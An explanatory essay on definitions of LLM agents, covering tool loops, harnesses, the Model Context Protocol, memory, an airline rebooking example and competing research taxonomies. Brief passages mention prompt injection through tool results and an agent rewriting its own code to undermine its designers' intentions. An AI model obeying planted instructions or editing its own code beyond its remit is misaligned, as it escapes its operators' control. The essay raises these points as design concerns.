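# What makes a large language model an agent, and what research on agentic models should settle

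## Language models, agents and the terms used to describe them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. In the loosest sense used by AI researchers, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In the early 2020s, engineers began connecting language models to software that can search the web, run code or change a database. They give the model a goal and let it work through many steps with little human help. These systems are called "AI agents", "LLM agents" or "agentic LLMs", and companies use them to write software and serve customers. Researchers still disagree about which features make a language model an agent, and about whether "agent" describes the model or the software around it.

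### What a language model does

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the preceding text, written P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the preceding text is called the context. In their example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Repeating these steps produces every longer output, such as an essay or a computer program. It also produces answers to questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely after that.

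The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training runs in stages, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes in order. Pretraining adjusts the parameters until the model gives high probability to the actual next token across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised finetuning then trains the model on a smaller set of worked examples, such as instructions with good answers or correct uses of a tool. Preference tuning shifts the model towards answers that people, or a stronger model in their place, rate more highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

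A trained model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window can hold hundreds of thousands of words or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin, but in the standard design the computation required grows with the square of the text's length.

Two further limits matter more for agents. One is that a model keeps no record between calls, because answering a prompt doesn't change its parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier exchanges with each new message, out of the user's sight.

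The other limit is that a model only produces text. If it writes "cancel the reservation", the reservation stands until another program reads those words and acts on them. Engineers call that program the harness, or scaffold. It builds the model's prompts, keeps records and determines when to call the model again. It also runs tool calls, which are structured text in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments.

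### The older idea of an agent

AI researchers were arguing about agents decades before they had language models. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Their simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. A table listing an action for every possible history of perceptions would describe its behaviour completely. Russell and Norvig call this mapping from histories to actions the agent function, and distinguish it from the agent program, the code that computes it.

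Russell and Norvig acknowledge that the definition is very broad. Even a pocket calculator can be seen as an agent that displays "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", though they add that this analysis would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They intend the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, proposed four criteria:

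- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, beyond merely responding.

They called this the weak notion of agency. Many of their colleagues used "agent" in a stronger sense, to mean a system that its builders describe or design in terms of belief, knowledge, intention and obligation.

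"Autonomy" already had two meanings at this point, and the difference still causes confusion. Wooldridge and Jennings use it to mean that an agent acts without intervention. Russell and Norvig use it to mean that an agent relies more on what it perceives than on what its designer built in. Their example of a creature with little autonomy is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and then comes out to pull the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and it will do so dozens of times without changing the plan. The wasp is autonomous in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense because nobody supervises it, but barely autonomous in Russell and Norvig's. Writers on language-model agents usually mean the absence of supervision.

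Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that Russell and Norvig's wording is too broad, because every program is an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. Their narrower definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect by its actions what it senses later. The agenda counts as the agent's own even if a designer supplied it. A thermostat meets this definition because it reads the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it reads next. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again.

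Like the payroll program, a language model by itself runs when called, returns its output and stops. The likeness is imperfect because each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next one, but that feedback stays inside the text. Once a harness passes the model's output to a booking system and returns the results, Franklin and Graesser's two objections mostly no longer apply. The model's parameters have not changed, which is one reason people who agree on the facts can still disagree about where the agency lies.

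### A passenger who wants another flight

An airline's customer-service agent shows what the extra machinery adds. Yao and colleagues built one of the best-known test versions for *τ-bench* (2024). The agent talks with a customer, played by another language model, and works on a database of bookings under the airline's written rules. A successor by Barres and colleagues, τ²-bench (2025), keeps the airline test. The version in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) gives the agent fourteen tools for acting on the airline's systems, including get_reservation_details, search_direct_flight, update_reservation_flights, cancel_reservation and transfer_to_human_agents.

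Suppose a passenger with a basic economy ticket for Tuesday asks to fly on Thursday instead. A model that only drafts replies can write a message confirming the change. But it has not seen the booking, and the database still has the passenger on Tuesday's flight after the message goes out.

An agent starts by calling get_reservation_details. The harness runs the function and returns the record, which shows a basic economy fare. The rules forbid changes to such tickets, so the agent has to refuse. In the example that Yao and colleagues give, it then proposes cancelling and rebooking instead. If the passenger agrees, the agent searches Thursday's flights, cancels the old booking and makes a new one. The order of the steps matters because an agent that cancels before it has found a free seat may leave the passenger without a flight.

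The standard vocabulary, much of it from reinforcement learning, applies easily to this example. The *environment* is what the agent observes and can change through its actions, here the database and the customer. An *observation* is what the agent receives after an action, such as a booking record, a list of flights, an error message or the passenger's reply. The *policy* is the rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next action. Russell and Norvig call this the agent function, and in an agentic LLM it is mostly the model itself. An airline's own policies are better called "rules" here to avoid confusion. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

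Leaving out the model's written reasoning, the history at step t is hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action. The policy selects the next action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ), and the environment returns oₜ₊₁. Because the model keeps no record between calls, the harness has to supply hₜ at every step, and a long trajectory can exceed the context window. The harness must then shorten the history or store part of it elsewhere, and the model may lose a detail it needs, such as the fact that a ticket is "basic economy".

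*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses τ²-bench to grade what an agent has done. It counts a run as a success only if the final state fully satisfies the customer's request within thirty turns. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures in such tasks: the agent gives wrong information, breaks a rule, leaves a transaction unfinished or misunderstands what the customer wants. A model that only drafts replies can also misinform a passenger, but it cannot cancel the wrong ticket.

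### From tool use to AutoGPT and after

Language models began to use tools in research projects. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked for answers in a text-only web browser. ReAct, a method introduced in 2022, combined written reasoning with actions such as consulting Wikipedia. According to van Duijn and colleagues, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier learning methods on one test of interactive decisions and 10 points higher on another. The idea reached a wide public on 30 March 2023, when Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT. A user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly to break the goals into subtasks and carry them out. AutoGPT was immediately popular but not very reliable. It tended to get stuck in loops, which its developers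 attributed to its failure to keep track of what it had already done, and every step cost money. OpenAI introduced function calling, a set format for tool requests, in 2023, and Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, in late 2024. The word "agentic" became common only in 2024. By late 2025 businesses were using agents mainly for programming and customer support.

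### Why the definition matters

Companies that sell agents define them differently. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes the two definitions side by side, and the difference between them affects which programs count as agents. For example, an airline program might follow a fixed script from the first message to the new ticket and call a language model only to word its replies. It could count as an agent under OpenAI's definition because it accomplishes a task on the passenger's behalf, but not under Anthropic's, because the script determines every step.

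In research, the main problem with the word "agent" is that it makes results hard to compare. Lassiter and Bent point out that the literature may use it for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that changes its behaviour with experience, although each needs a different kind of test. Their success rates therefore measure different things, and a laboratory trying to repeat a result may not know which features to reproduce.

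Users are also confused about agents. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues (2026), who found that people were unsure what an agent could do, how to instruct it and when they had to take over. Some hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response, a habit that Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". This is direct evidence of confusion about particular products, but only indirect evidence of confusion about the word "agent". A passenger could not learn from even a good definition whether a particular airline's agent may cancel a ticket without asking first. But the word is of little help to the passenger when it covers both drafting a message and cancelling a flight.

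In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, though they accepted that a loose term does little harm while people are building useful things with it. There are now four competing views of what the term should mean for language models. On the most practical view, an agent is a model running tools in a loop. On another, it is a system that reasons, acts and interacts, the three abilities around which van Duijn and colleagues organise the field. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree, which they call agenticness. On the most demanding view, a system is not an agent if it does not adapt to the consequences of its actions or hold goals of its own.

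The dispute over the word "agent" rests on five questions that evidence can help answer: whether reasoning before acting makes a better agent; whether the ability to act comes from the model, the harness or a group of agents; what a benchmark score shows about an agent; whether agents are reliable enough for tasks with many steps; and what goes wrong when they act with little supervision.

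## The view that an agent is a model running tools in a loop

Most engineers who build agents define them by how the software runs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gave this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had been reluctant to use the word "agent" because everyone who used it seemed to mean something different. When he asked for definitions on Twitter, he collected 211, and Google's Gemini model sorted them into 13 groups.

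"Tools in a loop" means that the model outputs a request for an action, the harness carries out the action, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. "To achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some products one model sets the goal for another. He makes no claim about human agency. In his view, AI agents can't form their own intentions or answer for what they do, as people can.

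### Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, prewritten code fixes the path from one step to the next, whereas in an agent the model chooses the path. Anthropic later adopted a shorter definition, which *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

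*New tools for building agents* (2025) gives OpenAI's looser definition, which is about accomplishing tasks independently. The press material for OpenAI's developer conference that October uses much the same words. Willison (2025) complained that such definitions cause confusion. They seem to cover the scripted airline program because they mention neither tools nor a loop.

But OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which is for developers, excludes that program. The guide says that an application is not an agent if it contains a language model but doesn't use it to control the workflow, and gives simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers as examples. It also describes a "while loop" as central to how an agent works. OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers therefore agree about most systems, and the disagreement is largely between OpenAI's technical documents and its publicity.

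Van Duijn and colleagues summarize how an agent is built as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The formula lists the parts but leaves out how they work together. A chatbot also has code around its model, but an agent's harness repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

### The loop as an algorithm

The loop is short enough to write out in full:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's request]

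repeat up to max_steps times:
    prompt = build_prompt(history)
    output = model(prompt)
    append output to history

    if output contains no tool call:
        return output to the user

    call = parse(output)
    if call is not permitted:
        observation = "call refused"
    else:
        observation = run(call)
    append observation to history

return "step limit reached"
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out these steps. Its first prompt contains general instructions, the list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, Codex runs it, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single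 request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Codex returns control to the user when the model writes a message without a tool call. Other harnesses also stop on an error, after a set number of steps, or when the model calls a tool reserved for final answers. Any of these conditions can be met without the agent having reached its goal. If an airline's booking tool fails and the model still writes that the passenger is on Thursday's flight, the loop ends just as it would after a successful booking, and someone has to check the booking to find out whether the agent succeeded. The "goal" in Willison's definition therefore guarantees only that the loop can stop.

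### A tool description and a tool call

The model can only request tools that its prompt describes. A description of the airline's flight search could look like this in the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of that standard that covers tool calls:

```json
{
  "name": "search_direct_flight",
  "description": "List direct flights on a given date.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
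    "properties": {
      "origin": {"type": "string"},
      "destination": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date"]
  }
}
```

To search for Thursday's flights from Boston to Chicago, the model produces the tool's name and three arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "search_direct_flight",
  "arguments": {"origin": "BOS", "destination": "ORD",
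                "date": "2026-12-10"}
}
```

The harness passes the call to the airline's system and receives a result, which it appends to the history:

```json
{
  "content": [{"type": "text",
               "text": "Flight 214, 09:40, 3 seats, $128"}],
  "isError": false
}
```

The wording of a tool's description affects how well the model uses the tool. When Anthropic's engineers built a coding agent, they spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. After moving to a different folder, the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. Overlap between tools also causes errors. OpenAI reports that some agents manage more than fifteen distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than ten similar ones.

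### The airline example, step by step

The table follows the loop as the agent rebooks the passenger with the basic economy ticket.

| Model call | New in the prompt | Model's output | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The airline's rules, the tool descriptions, the passenger's request | A call to get_reservation_details | Runs the call, which only reads data |
| 2 | The booking record, showing a basic economy fare | A message explaining that the ticket can't change and offering to cancel and rebook | Stops and waits for the passenger |
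| 3 | The passenger's agreement | A call to search_direct_flight | Runs the search |
| 4 | A list of Thursday's flights with free seats | A call to cancel_reservation | Checks permission, then cancels the booking |
| 5 | Confirmation of the cancellation | A call to the booking tool | Checks permission, then books the seat |

A sixth call produces the message telling the passenger about the new flight. The harness's code contains nothing about basic economy fares and doesn't require the search to come before the cancellation. The order comes from the model's outputs, which depend on the rules and results in its prompt. In a workflow, a programmer would have written that order into the code. That would be more predictable, but the programmer would have to foresee every kind of request, including a passenger who changes their mind after the search.

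### Long histories and memory

Every step makes the prompt longer. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds c more, the prompt at step t has p + (t − 1)c tokens. The harness sends np + cn(n − 1)/2 tokens over n steps, a total that grows with the square of the number of steps. For example, an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each of 100 steps sends about 5.5 million tokens, although its last prompt has only 104,000.

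Providers reduce this computation by caching, which means reusing the results for the part of a prompt that has not changed. Bolin explains that, with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. But the new prompt must begin with exactly the same text as the old one. An early version of Codex lost the benefit of caching because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order.

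Caching doesn't enlarge the context window, and a model may work less well long before the window is full. Anthropic describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall information as the context grows. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) notes that tool results, the model's reasoning and users' messages accumulate until the agent hits the limit or its operator is paying for text that no longer helps.

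One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set length. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model write a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, then continues with that summary and the five most recently used files. A less drastic method is to delete the raw results of old tool calls, since the agent rarely needs them again.

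An agent can also keep notes outside the context window and read them back. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude played the video game *Pokémon* and recorded how many steps it had spent training one character and how many levels the character had gained. After the harness cleared its context, the model read the notes and continued. MemGPT, which van Duijn and colleagues discuss, gives the model functions for reading and writing an external memory. Such memory fits Willison's definition, because the functions for storing and fetching notes are tools.

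Retrieval brings in documents that the agent did not write. A harness can search a collection before it calls the model and paste the best matches into the prompt, or it can give the model a search tool to use during the task, which Anthropic calls a "just in time" approach. Searching during the task keeps the prompt short but takes longer, and it relies on the model to search when it needs to. For example, an airline agent that has to look up the fare rules may cancel a ticket without reading them. Claude Code combines the two methods by loading a file of standing instructions at the start and finding other files as it needs them.

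### Errors and the Model Context Protocol

Tools fail often, and the harness determines what information the model receives about the failure. The Model Context Protocol separates errors in a request's form, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from errors in carrying it out. In its example of the second kind, an agent requests a departure date in the past, and the server replies that the date must be in the future and gives today's date. The protocol recommends passing such messages to the model. In the pseudocode, the message is an observation like any other, and the model can use it to correct the date and try again.

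The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is mainly meant to let any agent use any tool without special code for each pair. If ten applications each need to reach twenty services, developers working separately may have to write 200 connectors. With a common standard, they write ten clients and twenty servers. A client first gets a list of tools from a server, and the harness puts their descriptions in the model's prompt. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server and returns the result. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

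The revision released that month removed sessions, so a server no longer has to remember a client between calls. A server that manages a shopping basket, for example, now returns an identifier for the basket, and the model includes it in every later call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's developers argue that this is often better than a hidden session, because the model can pass identifiers from one tool to another. The model also has to keep track of the identifiers. If compaction removes the basket's identifier from the history, the basket still exists on the server but the agent can't reach it.

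Connecting outside tools makes permission checks more important. The protocol recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves each application to implement this. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. The sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Text that these tools return can also contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

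### Code execution and computer use

With named tools, a designer can list in advance everything an agent can do. The airline agent, for instance, has fourteen tools and can't change a ticket's price unless one of them allows it. But Codex has a tool called "shell" that runs commands on the user's computer, which lets the model read files, write and test a program, or delete a folder. A permission check based only on the tool's name can't distinguish a harmless command from a destructive one, because both are calls to "shell". The harness has to examine the command itself or limit what any command can affect.

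Computer use extends an agent's actions to software that people operate by hand. OpenAI recommends it for older systems with no programming interface. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, the model responds with a click or some typing, and the next picture is the observation. Programs such as OmniParser V2 help by turning the picture into a labelled list of buttons and icons. OpenAI released Operator, a computer-use product, in January 2025. Willison noted in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* that it frequently asked users to confirm before continuing, and that the people demonstrating it took over to enter credit card details.

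An agent of this kind could rebook the passenger through the airline's public website, without access to the airline's database. It would run the same algorithm with different tools and observations.

### The case for the view

The best argument for the view is that anyone with access to a system can check whether it is an agent. They need to confirm that the model's output selects the tool calls, a program runs them, the results return to the model, and the model can then make another call. People who disagree about whether the model understands the task or wants anything can still read the same code and reach the same answer.

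The definition also captures much of what older writers meant by an agent. Franklin and Graesser required that an agent's actions affect what it senses later, and the pseudocode meets this requirement by appending each observation to the history. Willison (2025) admired a version by the engineer Solomon Hykes, "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop", for joining the engineering definition to the academic one. The view also helps laboratories repeat results, because it makes clear that they need the model, the tool descriptions, the permission rules and the stopping conditions.

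The argument has two weaknesses. First, customers of a closed product can't read its code, so they can't apply the test in practice. Second, not everyone who uses the word "agent" shares the engineers' definition. Willison bases his claim that the field has converged on his own conversations with people who build these systems. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was still using "agent" for something like an employee or an intern, who would learn on the job and remember what they had been told. A coding agent could meet the engineers' definition but fall well short of Karpathy's.

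### A chatbot with one search tool

Suppose an airline's chatbot has one tool, a web search. If the harness runs a search for every question and pastes the results into the prompt, the chatbot is not an agent, because the model doesn't choose when to search. The chatbot is an agent if the model makes that choice, reads the results and can search again, though a customer may not notice the difference.

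Critics can object that this definition counts too many systems as agents. It puts the chatbot, which can't change a booking or anything else outside its own prompt, in the same class as a system that can cancel tickets. Defenders can accept this and reply that "agent" describes who controls the steps, while the list of tools describes what the system can affect. OpenAI's guide treats a system's effects separately, advising developers to rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high based on whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The defenders' reply works only for people who can see the list of tools, which includes engineers but not passengers.

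### A fixed workflow with a model inside

The scripted airline program is clearly a workflow, but several other patterns that Anthropic calls workflows are harder to place. In routing, a model sorts a request into a category and code sends it down the matching path. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a model divides a task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance and gives them to other models. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model produces a result and another criticises it, in a loop. When Anthropic applies this pattern to research, the evaluating model determines whether to search again. Such a system runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, so it fits Willison's definition of an agent, although Anthropic calls it a workflow.

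In *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, the developer Matt Pocock wrote that the distinction still felt like a gradient to him. A defender can answer by applying the test to each step instead of the whole system. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, either the code or the model's output determines what it does next. An airline might use a fixed script to identify the passenger, an agent to find the new flight, and a fixed script again to take payment. The test remains easy to check, but the result for the whole system is now a proportion. Anyone who wants a yes or no has to choose a threshold, and neither Willison's definition nor Anthropic's includes one.

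### A loop that never needs its second step

A passenger asks how heavy a bag may be. The limit is in the rules, which are already in the prompt, so the model answers at once and the loop ends on its first pass. The record of this run looks the same as one from a plain chatbot. In OpenAI's guide, the sample code for running an agent uses a similar question, about the capital of the United States.

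The natural reply is that the definition applies to systems, not single runs. Even on a day when every question is easy, the airline's program would have run a tool and called the model again if the first output had contained a tool call. This reply is sound, but it makes the classification depend on settings outside the model. If an operator changes max_steps to 1, the program can still request a search, but the model never receives the result, so under this definition the system is no longer an agent.

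If most questions in a test need only one model call, the score mainly reflects what the model already knew, even if the researchers ran the model inside a complete agent. Researchers should therefore report how many steps the runs took and how often the model used a result to choose its next action, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the score reflects more than prior knowledge.

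## The view that an agent reasons, acts and interacts, and the research agenda built on it

The engineers' definition describes how an agent runs. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) instead defines agentic LLMs by their abilities to reason, act and interact. Three of the survey's six authors later co-wrote the 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues. The survey uses the three abilities both to sort the literature and to propose future research, so any weakness in the definition also affects the research agenda.

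### What each ability requires

Plaat and colleagues use "reasoning" for whatever improves a decision before the agent commits to it. In the simplest method, chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In Tree of Thoughts, a separate program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has the model rate them, and goes back to try another when a path fails. They also count retrieval and self-reflection as reasoning. Self-Refine uses the same model with three different prompts, one for an answer, one for criticism of that answer and one for a revision.

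To act, an agent needs an interface to the outside world, such as tool calls, a browser or a robot. Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Plaat and colleagues also classify assistants for particular jobs under acting, including programs that take medical notes or advise on share trading.

Interacting requires a social environment with other agents in it. Some studies test a single model's social skills, such as negotiation. Others give several models roles in a team, or put many of them in an open-ended simulation. In a simulation by Park and colleagues (2023), 25 language-model characters lived in a small town. A user suggested a Valentine's Day party in a prompt, and the characters then passed on invitations and turned up at the right time.

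Each ability has roots in older fields, which had different aims. Plaat and colleagues trace reasoning to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and acting to robotics and autonomous systems. They trace interacting to multi-agent modelling and to connectionism, which studies how intelligent behaviour emerges from networks of simple units. Researchers first developed reasoning methods for language models to improve their answers, especially on school mathematics problems, and only later used these methods in agents.

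### Most systems have only some of the abilities

Plaat and colleagues found their papers by searching Google Scholar for "Agentic LLM" and following citations from the results. They kept only work based on language models and accepted unrefereed preprints from laboratories they considered reputable. Most of the papers date from 2024. This is a reasonable way to survey a young field, but it can't show how common each kind of agent is, because the search favours researchers who used that phrase.

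Most systems in the survey concentrate on one ability, and only some have all three. In the survey's table of reasoning methods, the entry in the interaction column is "Benchmark" in all 21 rows, meaning researchers had tested these methods on fixed sets of problems, without a social environment.

The survey includes partial cases to cover the relevant technology, which makes sense for a survey but leaves the definition of an agent unclear. If an agent needs all three abilities, much of the survey is about components of agents. If one ability is enough, a model that solves a school mathematics problem step by step is an agent, even though it affects nothing outside its text. The engineers' definition excludes that model because it runs no tools.

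### The data cycle

Plaat and colleagues also group the three abilities because each could help improve the others. In March 2025, they were responding to reports that developers were finding it harder to improve models with more text. They proposed a cycle in which better reasoning makes a model a more capable assistant, and capable assistants can take part in simulations with other agents. The assistants' work and the simulations both produce new records, and training the next model on these records should improve its reasoning.

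The cycle combines ordinary training on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning, in which the examples come from the policy's own actions and training adjusts the policy according to a reward. When the language model is the policy, the supply of examples depends on how long the agent runs and how varied its environment is, as well as on the size of the dataset. For example, an airline could run its agent on thousands of simulated requests, keep the trajectories that leave the database in the right state, and finetune the model on them.

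Parts of this cycle already work. Plaat and colleagues report that vision-language-action models trained on their own action sequences can do kitchen tasks and fold laundry without examples of those specific tasks. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, learned from its own attempts at problems. There is less evidence that interaction between agents produces useful training data. The survey cites a method for finetuning several models together, but most of the large social simulations it covers were meant to study behaviour.

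Plaat and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that errors fed back into training can make a model worse. Language models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements, and errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. A model trained on such chains may produce more errors, which then enter the next round of training. In the worst case, the model collapses, losing abilities it had.

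How serious this is depends on how well developers filter the trajectories. Suppose a share q of them are correct, and the filter keeps a correct one with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The share of errors in the new training data is then

(1 − q)f / (qt + (1 − q)f).

If the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the filter keeps 90% of the correct trajectories and 30% of the wrong ones, about 18% of the training data is wrong. If the agent succeeds on only 20% of harder tasks, the same filter leaves about 57% of the data wrong. Developers therefore need the best filters for the hardest tasks, which are also the tasks a model has the most to learn from.

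Plaat and colleagues recommend that models verify their own answers or take a majority vote over several attempts. But a model may repeat its mistake when it checks its own work, so f can stay high. A check outside the model, such as reading the airline's database or running a program's tests, is safer. The survey's best precedent, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself, and Go has exact rules for deciding who wins. A simulated society usually has no such rules, so the objection is strongest for the data that interaction would supply.

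The claims in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* have become firmer over time. In the March 2025 version, agentic LLMs "may provide" a solution to the shortage of training data. The abstract of the later journal version drops the "may", and Van Duijn and colleagues now call the process a "recursive self-improvement cycle". They have some grounds for the firmer claim, since training on problems with checkable answers has become a normal stage in building a model. But their evidence that existing methods are reaching a plateau is a 2024 talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much models have improved since.

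### Other ways of dividing the field

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent into brain, perception and action. The brain is mainly the language model and handles memory, knowledge and planning. Perception turns images, sounds and other signals into a form the model can use. Action covers text, tools and physical movement. Treating perception as a separate part draws attention to errors in input. For example, an agent that books flights through a website may fail because it misreads the screen. Plaat and colleagues have no separate category for such errors.

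The brain metaphor, however, hides the harness, which stores the agent's memory between calls. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how vulnerable people are when they use agents, keeps the brain, perception and action but adds memory as a fourth component. This is closer to how engineers build agents.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from older programs such as Soar, which modelled human problem-solving with explicit rules. Each rule applied when its condition matched the contents of the program's working memory. The paper compares a language model to a very large set of such rules. Given a text X, the model produces X followed by some continuation Y, with a probability for each possible Y. But nobody wrote these rules, and they are hard to read.

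"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" describes an agent by its memory, its actions and how it makes decisions. Working memory holds the current task. Long-term memory holds past events (episodic memory), facts (semantic memory), and the agent's code and model parameters (procedural memory). External actions affect the environment, while internal actions affect only the agent's memory. The internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory; reasoning, which updates working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each cycle the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, and carries one out.

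These terms make it easy to compare very different systems. SayCan, a kitchen robot, chooses among 551 fixed skills and has no internal actions. Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*, has all three kinds of internal action. It writes code for a new skill, tests it in the game and stores it if it works. Sumers and colleagues also use the scheme to decide what an agent may change. They would let a shop's assistant record its conversations with customers but not edit the stock list or its own code, since an agent that rewrites its code can introduce bugs or undermine its designers' intentions. Plaat and colleagues' three abilities don't cover what an agent may change. But Sumers and colleagues say little about groups of agents, because they treat other agents as part of the environment.

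Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make reasoning the central concept in their survey and divide the field into three layers. The foundational layer covers planning, tool use and search in a stable environment. The self-evolving layer adds feedback and memory, so that an agent can improve with experience. The collective layer covers agents that work together. In all three layers, Liu, Wei and colleagues distinguish methods that train the model's parameters from methods that don't change them.

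They also write the agent's policy as two steps. Let zₜ be the agent's reasoning at step t, aₜ its action, and hₜ its history, which here includes earlier reasoning. Then

π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π(zₜ | hₜ) · π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

For the basic economy passenger, zₜ might be "this fare can't be changed, so offer to cancel and rebook", and aₜ the message making that offer. The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any system that produces both a z and an a, so it doesn't show that the reasoning affects the action. If π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) is the same for every zₜ, the agent would have chosen its action the same way whatever it had written. Experiments are needed to test whether written reasoning affects actions.

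The table compares where the four divisions put the same features.

| Division | Memory | Tool calls | Other agents | Learning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaat and colleagues | Reasoning, mostly as part of self-reflection | Acting | Interacting | The data cycle |
| Xi and colleagues | Brain | Action | A separate topic, "agent society" | One of four things to evaluate |
| Sumers and colleagues | Working memory and three long-term stores | External actions | Part of the environment | An internal action |
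| Liu and colleagues | Self-evolving layer | Foundational layer | Collective layer | Self-evolving layer |

Liu and colleagues' layers are the most useful for judging whether an agent improves over a month of work. But Liu and colleagues treat tool use as a kind of reasoning, which makes some failures hard to classify. If an airline's booking tool goes down or has the wrong permission rules, better reasoning may not help. Sumers and colleagues' memory stores are more useful for finding out why an agent forgot a passenger's fare type.

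### Whether interaction is a criterion or a use

The four divisions differ most in how they treat other agents. Only Plaat and colleagues make interaction with other agents part of the definition, and the group has since dropped that requirement. In their book, van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy. They treat interaction as one of two classes of use, the other being assistance to people, though they still organise the book around reasoning, acting and interacting.

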